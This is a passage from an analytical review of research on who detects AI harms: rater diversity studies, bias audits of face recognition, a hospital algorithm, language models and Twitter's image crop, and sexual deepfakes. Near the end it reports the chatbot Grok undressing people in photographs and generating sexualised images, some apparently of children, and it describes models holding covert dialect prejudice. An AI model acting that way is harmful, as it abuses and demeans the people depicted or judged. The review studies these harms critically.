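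Rastogi and colleagues also compared the raters with three existing safety checks: a majority vote of policy raters, who are professionals trained to apply written safety rules, and two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three checks passed 307 of the 450 biased images (68%), but only 38% of the explicit ones and 35% of the violent ones. When the researchers treated the diverse raters' most common score as correct, all three checks missed many of the biased images. This makes sense, because a naked body looks much the same in any context, whereas a picture of "typical scientists" is biased only because of who is missing from it.

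But the way the researchers chose the images exaggerates how much the policy raters missed. The images came from a contest in which people submitted pictures they considered unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured those on which the policy raters had disagreed with each other or with the submitter, and any raters would seem to miss a lot in a test made up largely of their own doubtful cases. Of the 2,308 images in the original collection that the submitter and all the policy raters called unsafe, only 55 reached the final set. By the researchers' counts, a majority of policy raters had flagged about 53% of the original collection, compared with 24% of the final 1,000.

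The policy raters' backgrounds are unknown too, so their misses could come from their training or from their social position. The experts in DICES flagged many conversations that the crowd had passed, so if they erred, they flagged too much. Trained staff can have blind spots, but the two datasets don't show whether they generally flag too little or too much.

### Who objects to biased search results

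The most direct test of whether people notice bias against their own group used image searches. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (2024), Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues showed each participant three search results that earlier researchers had identified as biased. One showed only men for "doctor" or "professor style", another showed only heterosexual couples, and the third showed only white babies or only white male chief executives. Participants rated how harmful each result was on a seven-point scale. The analysis covers 2,179 participants, all in the United States, although the abstract gives 2,197.

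The table compares each marginalised group's odds of giving a higher harm rating with everyone else's, after controlling for the other factors in the study. A value of 2 would mean double the odds.

| Search results showed | Marginalised gender | Marginalised sexuality | Marginalised race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only men | 1.89 | 1.25 | No clear difference |
| Only heterosexual couples | 1.56 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
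| Only white babies or white male executives | 1.82 | 1.54 | No clear difference |

Unlike the results for gender and sexuality, the results for race showed people of colour rating the outputs about as harmful as white people did, or slightly less harmful. The statistical models control for experience of discrimination, which could hide part of race's effect, but the raw percentages show a similar result. For the white babies and executives, 62.9% of people of colour and 66.2% of white people chose one of the harmful ratings.

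If marginalised people are better at recognising harms only when those harms relate to their own situation, each group should stand out most on the results that concern it. Gay, lesbian and bisexual participants fit this pattern, since their odds of objecting were highest for the pictures of heterosexual couples. Women and gender minorities fit it less well because they objected nearly as strongly to the white babies and executives as to the male doctors, although the executives were also all men. People of colour did not fit the pattern at all.

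Kingsley and colleagues speculate that years of public discussion have made everyone more alert to racial bias, which would reduce any difference between groups. This is consistent with comments from some participants, who judged a result harmless because it showed people of different races. One of them noticed that the wedding pictures had more straight couples, but still thought the racial mix made them harmless.

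People who reported more discrimination in everyday life rated all three kinds of result as more harmful, even when compared with people of the same gender, sexuality and race. Having friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexuality raised the odds of a higher rating by 28% to 40%. Ties to people of a marginalised race had no clear effect, and neither did familiarity with algorithms. These results give some support to the prediction that experience matters more than identity alone, and that outsiders can learn from people they know.

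However, a higher rating does not mean a more accurate one. Every participant also rated a neutral search for flowers or trees, but the published models leave those ratings out, so they can't show which participants would have objected to any search result. The written answers suggest that many people disagreed about values rather than about what the pictures showed. Of 108 answers from people who found a result harmless, 47 came from participants who could see that every doctor pictured was a man but argued that the search engine was simply doing its job.

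### When outsiders object more than insiders

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 social media posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders judged whether each post would be toxic to that group. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Overall, outsiders called more posts toxic, although people sometimes expect members of a targeted group to flag more. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

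The detection claim could still be true, because someone who knows a community well may recognise that a rude-sounding phrase is a joke or a reclaimed insult, and so raise fewer false alarms. Carol, the best of the three invented raters described earlier, flagged fewer than half as many replies as Beth. If insiders resemble Carol, a company that trains its filter on outsiders' labels will delete harmless posts by the people it means to protect.

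But the experiment can't show that insiders are more accurate, because Suvarna and colleagues treat the insiders' verdict as correct by definition. That is reasonable when the question is what a group finds toxic. The 27.5% figure is also hard to interpret on its own. The raters agreed only moderately on any group's posts, so two sets of three insiders would often have reached different verdicts too.

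### How little demographics reveal about one rater

Other researchers have measured how much of the variation in ratings comes from who the raters are, and have usually found that very little does. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to combine. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

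Race and sexual orientation did not help predict the ratings on their own. Groups that tended to give higher ratings included women, frequent social media users and people who had experienced abuse online. More educated people and liberals tended to give lower ratings, contrary to the stereotype of who objects. But experience of abuse may not always make people more sensitive. Homan and colleagues cite a study of 17,280 raters in which people who often saw others being abused online were less likely to call posts toxic.

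Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied people who labelled tweets as sexist or not. Demographics accounted for about 8% of the variation in their labels, though one might expect women and men to differ about sexism. Homan and colleagues' figure of about 28% is much higher, but their model also included which of three rounds of data collection each rating came from, and the biggest differences were between rounds.

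In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES. Giving the model the rater's identity improved its predictions a great deal. Giving it the rater's age, gender, race and education helped less, and mainly when the combination was so rare that it identified one individual. For people who were not in the training data, demographics added almost nothing. Demographics helped more in an earlier study, *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), where the two most useful facts for predicting a person's ratings were race and whether the person thought toxic comments online were a problem.

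A low share of variation is what we should expect from the gaps in DIVE. If two equally large groups differ by d standard deviations, membership explains

d² / (d² + 4)

of the variation between their members. For the gap of 0.25 between Black and white raters, this is about 1.5%. So the two kinds of study agree with each other, though one emphasises that a difference exists and the other that it is small.

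A small average difference can also hide large differences on a few outputs. Suppose that Black and white raters differ by 34 percentage points on one conversation in twenty and agree on all the others. Their average gap is then less than two points, and race explains almost none of the variation. Yet a company with an all-white panel would badly misjudge that one conversation in twenty. If the first prediction is right and marginalised people's advantage is limited to harms that concern them, we would see this pattern. Averages over hundreds of mixed prompts are a poor test for it, but researchers can look for it by testing only outputs about the group in question.

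The studies of individual differences suggest that a company choosing raters needs several people from each group. Black women, for example, disagree with one another almost as much as people in general do, so hiring one does not show the company what Black women as a group think. The company would also do better to ask raters about relevant experience than to rely on a demographic form.

AI models are poor substitutes for the missing people. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small Google model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would, the correlation between its scores and the real group's rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. Mohammadi and colleagues found that such role-play often failed to make models' labels more like people's, and sometimes made them worse. However, models that rate without playing a role do not necessarily favour the majority. *Evaluating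 how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human raters on four tasks and found no consistent lean towards any gender, race or level of education.

### Evaluation by people working together

Almost all the raters so far worked alone and could not discuss their ratings with each other. If a standpoint takes collective work to achieve, group discussions should come closer to one than individual ratings do.

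Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability, then discussed and marked up its replies. The participants were bothered by stereotypes they knew from films and daily life, such as the disabled person who inspires others merely by living an ordinary life, or the non-disabled person who comes to the rescue. They rarely found a reply blatantly offensive. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a paper on disabled people's privacy when they use chatbots, summarises their judgement of the replies as "subtly offensive and reductive".

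A standard rating form would probably miss a stereotype that only shows up across many replies. One story about an inspiring wheelchair user does little harm, and a rater who sees it alone has no reason to flag it. If 80 of 100 stories about wheelchair users are like that, the chatbot is repeating a stereotype, but somebody has to read many replies and name the pattern before anyone can count it. The women who coined "sexual harassment" similarly had to compare many experiences and name what they had in common.

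The focus groups had no comparison group, so they can't show that disabled people found more than others would have. They also can't separate what participants already knew from what they learned by talking to each other. Researchers could test both by planting factual errors about disability, such as wrong advice on a wheelchair user's legal rights, in half of a set of chatbot replies. They would randomly assign disabled and non-disabled people to judge the replies either alone or after a discussion. Because the researchers would know which replies were wrong, they could calculate d′ for all four conditions. If discussion improved disabled people's d′ more than non-disabled people's, that would be good evidence that a standpoint is something a group achieves.

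*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) shows that some of this knowledge can spread beyond the community that produced it. The study compared how ChatGPT and trained members of the disability community annotated language that demeans disabled people. Disabled participants who read both sets of annotations agreed with each equally often. They preferred ChatGPT's for their consistency and accessible style, though they valued the emotional depth of the human ones. But in a study that *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites, other disabled people called models' explanations of ableism "cold, calculated, and condescending".

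ChatGPT's good performance fits Tilton's view that people outside a group can learn what its members know. Disabled people have written about demeaning language for decades, and language models learn from what people write. The result doesn't show whether a model would recognise a kind of prejudice that nobody had yet described.

Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can also draw on affected groups. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) designed a method called STAR, which gives each tester a specific rule to try to break and often a specific group to target. People from the targeted group then judge whether the chatbot broke the rule, and when raters disagree, another person reads their reasons and decides. A minority's argument can therefore still affect the decision, whereas a vote would discard it. Raters from the targeted group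 were more likely than others to say that the chatbot had broken a rule. The researchers describe these raters' labels as more sensitive, but raters who simply had a lower threshold for calling something a violation would also flag more. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, insiders were usually less likely to flag than outsiders, so matching raters to targets doesn't reliably raise or lower the number of flags.

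### Token and unpaid participation

Critics object that companies ask marginalised people for help without giving them money or influence in return. The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues (2022) call this practice "participation-washing". The complaint about money doesn't apply to most of the experiments above. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average, and Kingsley and colleagues paid $12 an hour. The complaint applies better to users who find faults on their own and report them without pay.

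It also applies to bias bounties, contests in which a company offers prizes for finding bias in its systems. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its photo-cropping algorithm. If 50 people each spend 20 hours competing for a single $5,000 prize, a company gets 1,000 hours of work for $5 an hour, and 49 people earn nothing.

Nathan Dennler and colleagues, working with the organisation Queer in AI, asked queer people what they thought of such contests. At their workshop, described in *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), some participants extended existing lists of AI harms to cover queer people the lists had left out. Others started from a particular AI system and created their own categories of harm, or redesigned the bounty itself. Participants also questioned who would own the findings, whom the prizes would reward and whether bounties would reduce harm at all. Dennler and colleagues concluded that communities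 should own the process. The participants were comfortable being visible in queer spaces, so the workshop is less informative about those who have most to fear from exposure.

Their complaint is partly about who defines harm. Kingsley and colleagues' participants could say how harmful a search result was, but the researchers had already chosen which biases to show them. The focus groups on disability had more freedom to define harm, and they found a problem that a list of offensive words would not include. The drawback of community ownership is that a developer can't compare two systems if each community tests them against different categories. A developer could keep a common set of tests and pay communities to add their own.

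Participation is still token if a company pays people well but ignores what they find. Developers could answer this part of the criticism by publishing how many problems each outside group reported, how many the company fixed and how long each fix took. Researchers could also use those records to check whether companies respond more slowly to marginalised groups than to other people who report equally serious problems.

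Rating can also hurt the people who do it. Some people may be good at recognising racist images because such images have been aimed at them, and rating exposes them to more. Rastogi and colleagues hid each picture until the rater chose to see it, and let people skip any they didn't want to judge. Kingsley and colleagues propose sharing the work with allies, such as friends and relatives of marginalised people. This would spread the burden, but their study shows only that such allies give higher harm ratings. Before relying on allies, a company should check whether they catch the same faults as marginalised raters do.

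## Audits of deployed systems, and who noticed the faults first

Auditors can establish as fact that a face-recognition program identified the wrong person, whereas raters may never agree on whether a picture is harmful. Auditors can also count such errors separately for each group. Their counts strongly support the exposure claim, although the size of the gap between groups, and sometimes its direction, varies between products.

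### Programs that read faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The gaps in error rates between women and men overall were smaller, at 8 to 21 percentage points, so an audit by gender alone would have hidden much of the problem.

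The three companies then updated their programs and greatly reduced the gaps, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the programs, errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. But they also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out, and these misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Publicity seems to have improved the named products more than the industry as a whole.

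Some freely available programs that classify gender from faces still do badly on women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports a test of three of them on faces made by image generators. One of them, DeepFace, was right about at least 98.5% of the men. On one generator's pictures of "unhappy" women it was right only 11.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for "happy" women. Some of the errors may have occurred because the generator drew women whose faces didn't look female.

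Misidentifying someone is usually more serious than misjudging their gender, because it can lead to an arrest. British police compare photographs of unknown suspects with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software they use. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 others, balanced by gender and ethnicity. The software returns a photo only if its similarity score is above a threshold, which the police can adjust. In this test, a false match means the software returned a photo when the right person wasn't in the database.

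| Group | False matches, threshold 0.8 | False matches, threshold 0.9 | Correct matches, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The higher threshold removed all the false matches, but the software then missed about 8% of the people who were in the database.

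The danger also grows with the size of the database. If each photo of a similar-looking stranger has the same small chance of a false match, and a search of N photos gives a false match with probability q, then a search of ten times as many gives one with probability

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

For Black women at the lower threshold, this would raise the rate from 9.9% to about 65%. The real figure depends on how many Black women are in the police database and on photo quality, but a test with 180,000 photos could understate the rate considerably.

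UK police forces already knew that their facial recognition system was biased, so better detection would not have helped. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces successfully lobbied to keep using the system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the government and police.

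The government has since chosen different software for a new national service. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that, at some settings, this software is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between demographic groups. The groups' results may still have differed, and the police will be able to change the settings.

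In Essex, by contrast, a live police facial recognition system was more likely to correctly identify Black people than others, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras, and the system correctly identified about half of those on its watchlist. Even if every match is correct, a system that identifies wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people may produce unequal numbers of arrests. False matches were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the actors. If race made no difference, the chance of at least four of the six being Black would be about 4%.

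Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless states that neither the Cambridge study nor a second one found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. Six cases are too few to be conclusive, but the Cambridge researchers had written that the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance alone. The second study, by the National Physical Laboratory (2026), also found that the system identified Black men most reliably, but the difference was not statistically significant. Essex Police paused the cameras, then decided to restart them at a threshold where the laboratory had found no significant bias.

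### An algorithm that mistook cost for need

Many American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) compared its scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral, the Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than the white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

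The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. If hospitals spent $900 a year per illness on one group and $700 on another, for example, a patient in the second group would need 29% more illnesses (900/700 ≈ 1.29) to reach the same predicted cost.

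Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84% in a national dataset. An ordinary accuracy test would not have found the fault, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

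Outsiders can rarely repeat this audit, since they need both the algorithm's scores and the patients' records. Chatbots are easier to test. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or gay. This differs from the hospital, where Black patients missed out on referrals, but an unnecessary procedure or psychiatric assessment can also do harm. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich.

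### Prejudice against a dialect

Developers have trained chatbots not to make openly racist statements. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether prejudice remained when nobody mentioned race. They gave five language models, including GPT-4, pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English (beginning, for example, "I be so happy") and the other in standard American English ("I am so happy"). The models then had to describe the speaker or make a decision about them.

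The models linked African American English to adjectives such as "lazy" and "dirty", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's only evidence was a short text, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the researchers mentioned race directly, the models gave much more favourable descriptions. Human feedback training had reduced the open prejudice but not the hidden kind, so a developer who tested only for open prejudice would have concluded that the training had worked.

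Minh Duc Bui and colleagues (2025) found a similar prejudice against speakers of German dialects in every model they tested. But calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the model a text in dialect, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found for race. Developers had probably put more effort into suppressing racism than into suppressing prejudice against speakers of dialects such as Bavarian. Both teams used hypothetical decisions, so their results show what could happen if an employer or a court relied on such a model, but not how often this happens.

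### Finding faults through everyday use

Hong Shen and colleagues (2021) coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases where ordinary users notice that a system is behaving badly and investigate it together. Typically somebody posts an example, others spread it, people suggest explanations and test them, and eventually some press the company for a remedy. Unlike the raters in the experiments described earlier, these users also choose what to examine.

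This freedom matters because experts can test only the hypotheses that occur to them, as Lam, Gordon and colleagues point out in *End-User Audits* (2022). An engineer who has never worried about how an employer will react to her hair is unlikely to type "unprofessional hairstyles" into an image search. Users who searched for it found mostly photographs of Black women.

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people find such examples. They recruited 23 people, many of them from marginalised groups, and watched them look for bias in Google Images. Over the next two weeks, 22 of the participants submitted 160 reports of possible harm from the systems they used. Of these reports, 74 came from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Some of the participants then discussed a selection of the reports in workshops.

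Participants often began with something from their own lives. A woman who described herself as plus-size noticed that pictures of "a group of people" left out larger bodies. But as many participants drew on conversations and relationships with others as on their own identity (11 each). One searched for "gamer" because her partner played video games and they had talked about how few women did. This fits the prediction that outsiders can learn where to look, although the researchers didn't compare what people found using each source of knowledge.

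Participants usually tested a suspicion by making comparisons. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood". Others searched for men nagging after a search for "nagging" had shown mostly women. But participants sometimes reached opposite conclusions from the same search. One thought the results for "beautiful woman" included every race, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone.

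Some participants predicted a bias, found little or no evidence of it and concluded that they had been right. The researchers paid $5 for each report, up to $30, and encouraged people to send in cases they weren't sure about. That is a sensible way to collect ideas, but it gave participants little reason to be more careful and makes false alarms more likely. The researchers counted 77 of the 160 reports as describing something both algorithmic and harmful, but nobody tested the systems to find out how many of the reports were right.

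### The Twitter crop

In 2020, users of Twitter, now called X, raised an alarm about how the site cropped photographs, and the company later checked their concern with thousands of measurements. The site cropped large photographs to fit people's screens, using a program that predicted where a viewer would look first. The program scored every part of the picture and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. If two people stood far apart in a photograph, the preview would leave one of them out.

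On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, noticed that Twitter kept showing his face instead of a Black colleague's, even after he had swapped their positions. Other users then tested their own pairs of photographs. The best-known test paired Barack Obama with the white senator Mitch McConnell, and Twitter showed McConnell in either arrangement.

This was weaker evidence than it seemed. The program always gives the same answer for the same picture, so ten layouts of the same two faces are closer to one trial than to ten. People also share surprising results more than dull ones. Suppose that 1,000 people each test one Black and one white face, and the program selects the white face 540 times. If 10% of the people who get the white face post the result, but only 1% of those who get the Black face do, about 92% of the posts will show the white face selected.

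Twitter checked its image-cropping program for racial bias before the complaints, but its test was too small to detect a modest bias reliably. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that the company tested the program before launch on 200 pairs of white and Black faces and found no bias. A test of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. If the program chose white faces 54% of the time, the test would detect the bias only about one time in five. Twitter would have needed about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

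Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra then ran a much larger audit for Twitter, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They paired photographs of celebrities at random and made 10,000 comparisons for each pair of groups. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the overall results as differences from an even split, and the table converts these differences into shares.

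| What users alleged | What Twitter's researchers found |
|---|---|
| The crop favours white people over Black people | It chose white people about 54% of the time (57% among women and 52% among men) |
| The crop favours men over women | It chose women about 58% of the time |
| The crop focuses on women's bodies | About 3 crops in 100 missed the head, for women and men alike, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt |

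The users were right that the program favoured white faces, though the bias was far smaller than the Obama example suggested. They were wrong about the direction of the gender bias. The researchers also found no support for the complaint about women's bodies, but they looked at only 100 photographs of each gender and called the analysis preliminary.

Even the figures for race are less certain than they look. Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one point, which covers the random pairing but not the choice of photographs. They had only 213 photographs of white women and 606 of white men. If each photograph has a fixed power to attract the crop, a rough margin of error that allows for this is

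1.96 × √[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)],

where m and n are the numbers of photographs in the two groups. For women this is about 4.5 points, so the gap of seven points is probably real. For men it is about 2.8 points, so the gap of two could be an accident of which photographs the researchers had.

The result also depended on the background. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the bias reversed among men and shrank among women. They suspect that the program responds to contrast, since most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. In a Twitter user's informal test of 92 pairs with plain white backgrounds, the program had favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues insist that this explanation doesn't excuse the bias.

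The four-point difference mattered because the program turned tiny differences in score into all-or-nothing decisions, and everyone who saw the same picture saw the same crop. Yee and colleagues argued that equal rates would not have solved the problem, because people would still have had no say in how they appeared. Twitter accepted this, and by May 2021 its phone apps showed photographs of standard shapes in full.

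### Complaints that were loud and complaints that were right

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) examined 17,984 tweets about the cropping complaint and three other user campaigns. Some users proposed explanations or gathered evidence, while others spread the news, put it in context or expressed outrage. Spreading the news and expressing outrage seemed especially important for getting companies and governments to respond. If so, a company's response is poor evidence that a complaint was accurate.

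One of the campaigns concerned the Apple Card, a credit card launched in 2019. Several husbands reported receiving much higher credit limits than their wives, although the couples shared their finances. DeVos and colleagues list this among cases of users uncovering bias. But New York's Department of Financial Services examined the records of about 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share a bank account can have different credit histories. A woman whose loans have always been in her husband's name may still be at a disadvantage, but the card's algorithm would not be the cause.

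Like the histories of earlier technologies, studies of everyday auditing leave out most suspicions that were never confirmed. They also don't compare the faults they cover with faults that affect everyone equally, so they can't show whether affected people notice faults first.

The cases above suggest that who notices a fault first depends partly on what people can see. Buolamwini, who is Black, began her research after face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. Anyone with two photographs could test Twitter's crop, and the person who started that investigation was white. But no patient could have discovered the fault in the hospital algorithm, because patients saw neither their own scores nor anyone else's. People in the police database don't learn about false matches unless an officer acts on one. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested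 for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after face-recognition software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. He could tell that the police had the wrong man, but not that the software made such mistakes more often with Asian faces.

Some developers ask users for help with faults that can be seen from outside. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had done this. The interviewees wanted users to find problems their teams had missed, and to provide evidence that would help them argue for fairness work inside their companies. They described fears of bad publicity and profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. A user's report was useful to them even when they already knew about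 the problem, because it could persuade managers to act.

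## Sexual deepfakes: a record of warnings and responses

Journalists and the women shown in sexual deepfakes began warning about them in 2017 and 2018, and most of the laws against them date from 2024 or later. People make sexual deepfakes deliberately, whereas nobody at Twitter meant its image crop to favour white faces. Developers who want to prevent this harm therefore have to consider what users will try to do as well as what the system does by accident.

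Sexual deepfakes are one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery, or sexual images of people made or shared without their consent. Fake images can do damage even when they aren't made with AI. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Deepfakes, Real Harm* describes Neeta, a 19-year-old from a poor settlement in Delhi whom a researcher met in 2019. Neeta was about to apply to university when her ex-boyfriend circulated fake nude pictures of her. She couldn't convince her family that they were fake, and her community blamed her.

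### The first warnings

In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported in *Motherboard*, a technology magazine, that a Reddit user was using AI to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Two months later, Reddit banned the forum where people traded such videos. In April 2018 a fake sexual video circulated of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist and critic of the government. She later wrote that the police had been reluctant to register her complaint and that she had begun to censor herself.

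Ayyub found out about the video when a contact sent it to her, and Cole found the story on the men's forum. The men who traded these videos knew about them before the women did, which fits poorly with the prediction that affected people often notice a harm first. But the women could explain better than anyone the effect of a video that everybody knew might be fake.

Officials worried more about forged speeches than about sexual deepfakes. When the US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, it was mainly concerned with national security and elections, although the law professor Danielle Citron told it what had happened to Ayyub. That September Deeptrace, a company that developed tools to detect deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. The pornographic ones targeted only women. In 2020, *The Three Harms of Gendered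 Technology* cited publicly available software that generated nude pictures of women as an example of how technology harms them.

The people who warned about sexual abuse had identified the main use of the technology, which gives the detection claim some support. But they were describing abuse that had already begun, which is easier than forecasting it. Deeptrace's search also included websites devoted to sexual deepfakes, so its 96% figure applies only to the videos it found and may be too high for deepfakes as a whole.

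### Who is targeted

A 2023 count reported that 98% of the 95,820 deepfake videos it found were pornographic, and that 99% of the people in the pornographic videos were women. Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026), in *Geographies of Hope*, repeat these figures from another article, which took them from a commercial website about security products. The Victorian Women's Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026) also gives the 99% figure, citing Australia's online safety regulator. All of these sources probably rely on the 2023 count rather than on independent evidence.

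However, when Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. Men reported this at least as often as women did.

Both results could be right. A count of videos includes a famous actress again each time someone makes a new video of her, while a survey counts each person once. Surveys also pick up threats and images that people send privately, which a search of public websites would not find. But people can't report images they don't know exist.

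Careless answers are a bigger problem when a harm is rare. Suppose that 1.2% of 16,000 respondents are real victims, and that 1% of the others tick "yes" by mistake or as a joke. The survey would then record 192 true reports and 158 false ones, together 2.2% of the sample. Nearly half of the reported victims would not be victims. If men gave more careless answers than women, the false reports could also hide a real difference in how often men and women are victims.

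Men and boys are targets of a related crime, sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more. Henry and Umbach (2024) found that about one adult in seven had received a threat to share intimate images, with a somewhat higher rate among men. Among children, financial sextortion mainly targets boys. Between October 2021 and March 2023, US authorities received reports of at least 12,600 victims under 18, most of them boys, and linked at least 20 suicides to the crime. Most of these cases involved real pictures, but some blackmailers now use fake ones. The exposure claim therefore holds for published sexual deepfakes, which overwhelmingly show women, but does not extend to all sexual blackmail.

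The share of teenagers who have heard about a sexual deepfake can be much higher than the share who have been targeted. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a finding that 15% of US high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. If every school had 1,000 students, and in 15% of schools one student had been targeted and everyone had heard about it, the survey would give the same 15%, but only about one student in 6,700 would be a victim.

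Women in public life are easier to study because researchers can search for their names. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and reported the women as one in six of the female members. But for many of the 50, the search found only a page in their name that linked to an image-making tool, or a leftover search result. It found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, or about one woman in 35. Associating a politician's name with such a site is also abuse, but most readers would take "one in six" to mean that the images existed.

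### From famous women to anyone

Image generators became widely available to the public in 2022, and some developers let people download and modify them. Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied versions that people had adapted to depict a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, nearly all on the website Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects included people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers as well as celebrities.

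The researchers checked 2,000 of these models more closely and found that 96% depicted women, whom they identified by name. They generated no images, for ethical reasons, and instead judged each model's purpose from its labels and description. Many of the descriptions pointed to sexual use, but the total of 35,000 includes models that people may have used only for harmless pictures. The number of images people made can't be worked out from the downloads either, and could be far more or far fewer than 15 million.

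The study appeared on 7 May 2025. Within three weeks Civitai had promised to remove every model that depicted a real person, according to an update to the Oxford press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). The promise came 21 months after the website 404 Media reported on Civitai's trade in such models in August 2023. Payment companies were also putting pressure on Civitai by then, so the study may have mattered less than the timing suggests.

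### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress people in ordinary photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images it examined, 53% showed people in "minimal attire". Among those, 81% were of women and 2% appeared to show minors. Some people may have asked for the pictures of themselves, so these figures don't measure abuse directly.

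Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in 11 days. The number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million images. An estimate of 23,000 implies about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. The group counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, not all of which are necessarily illegal.

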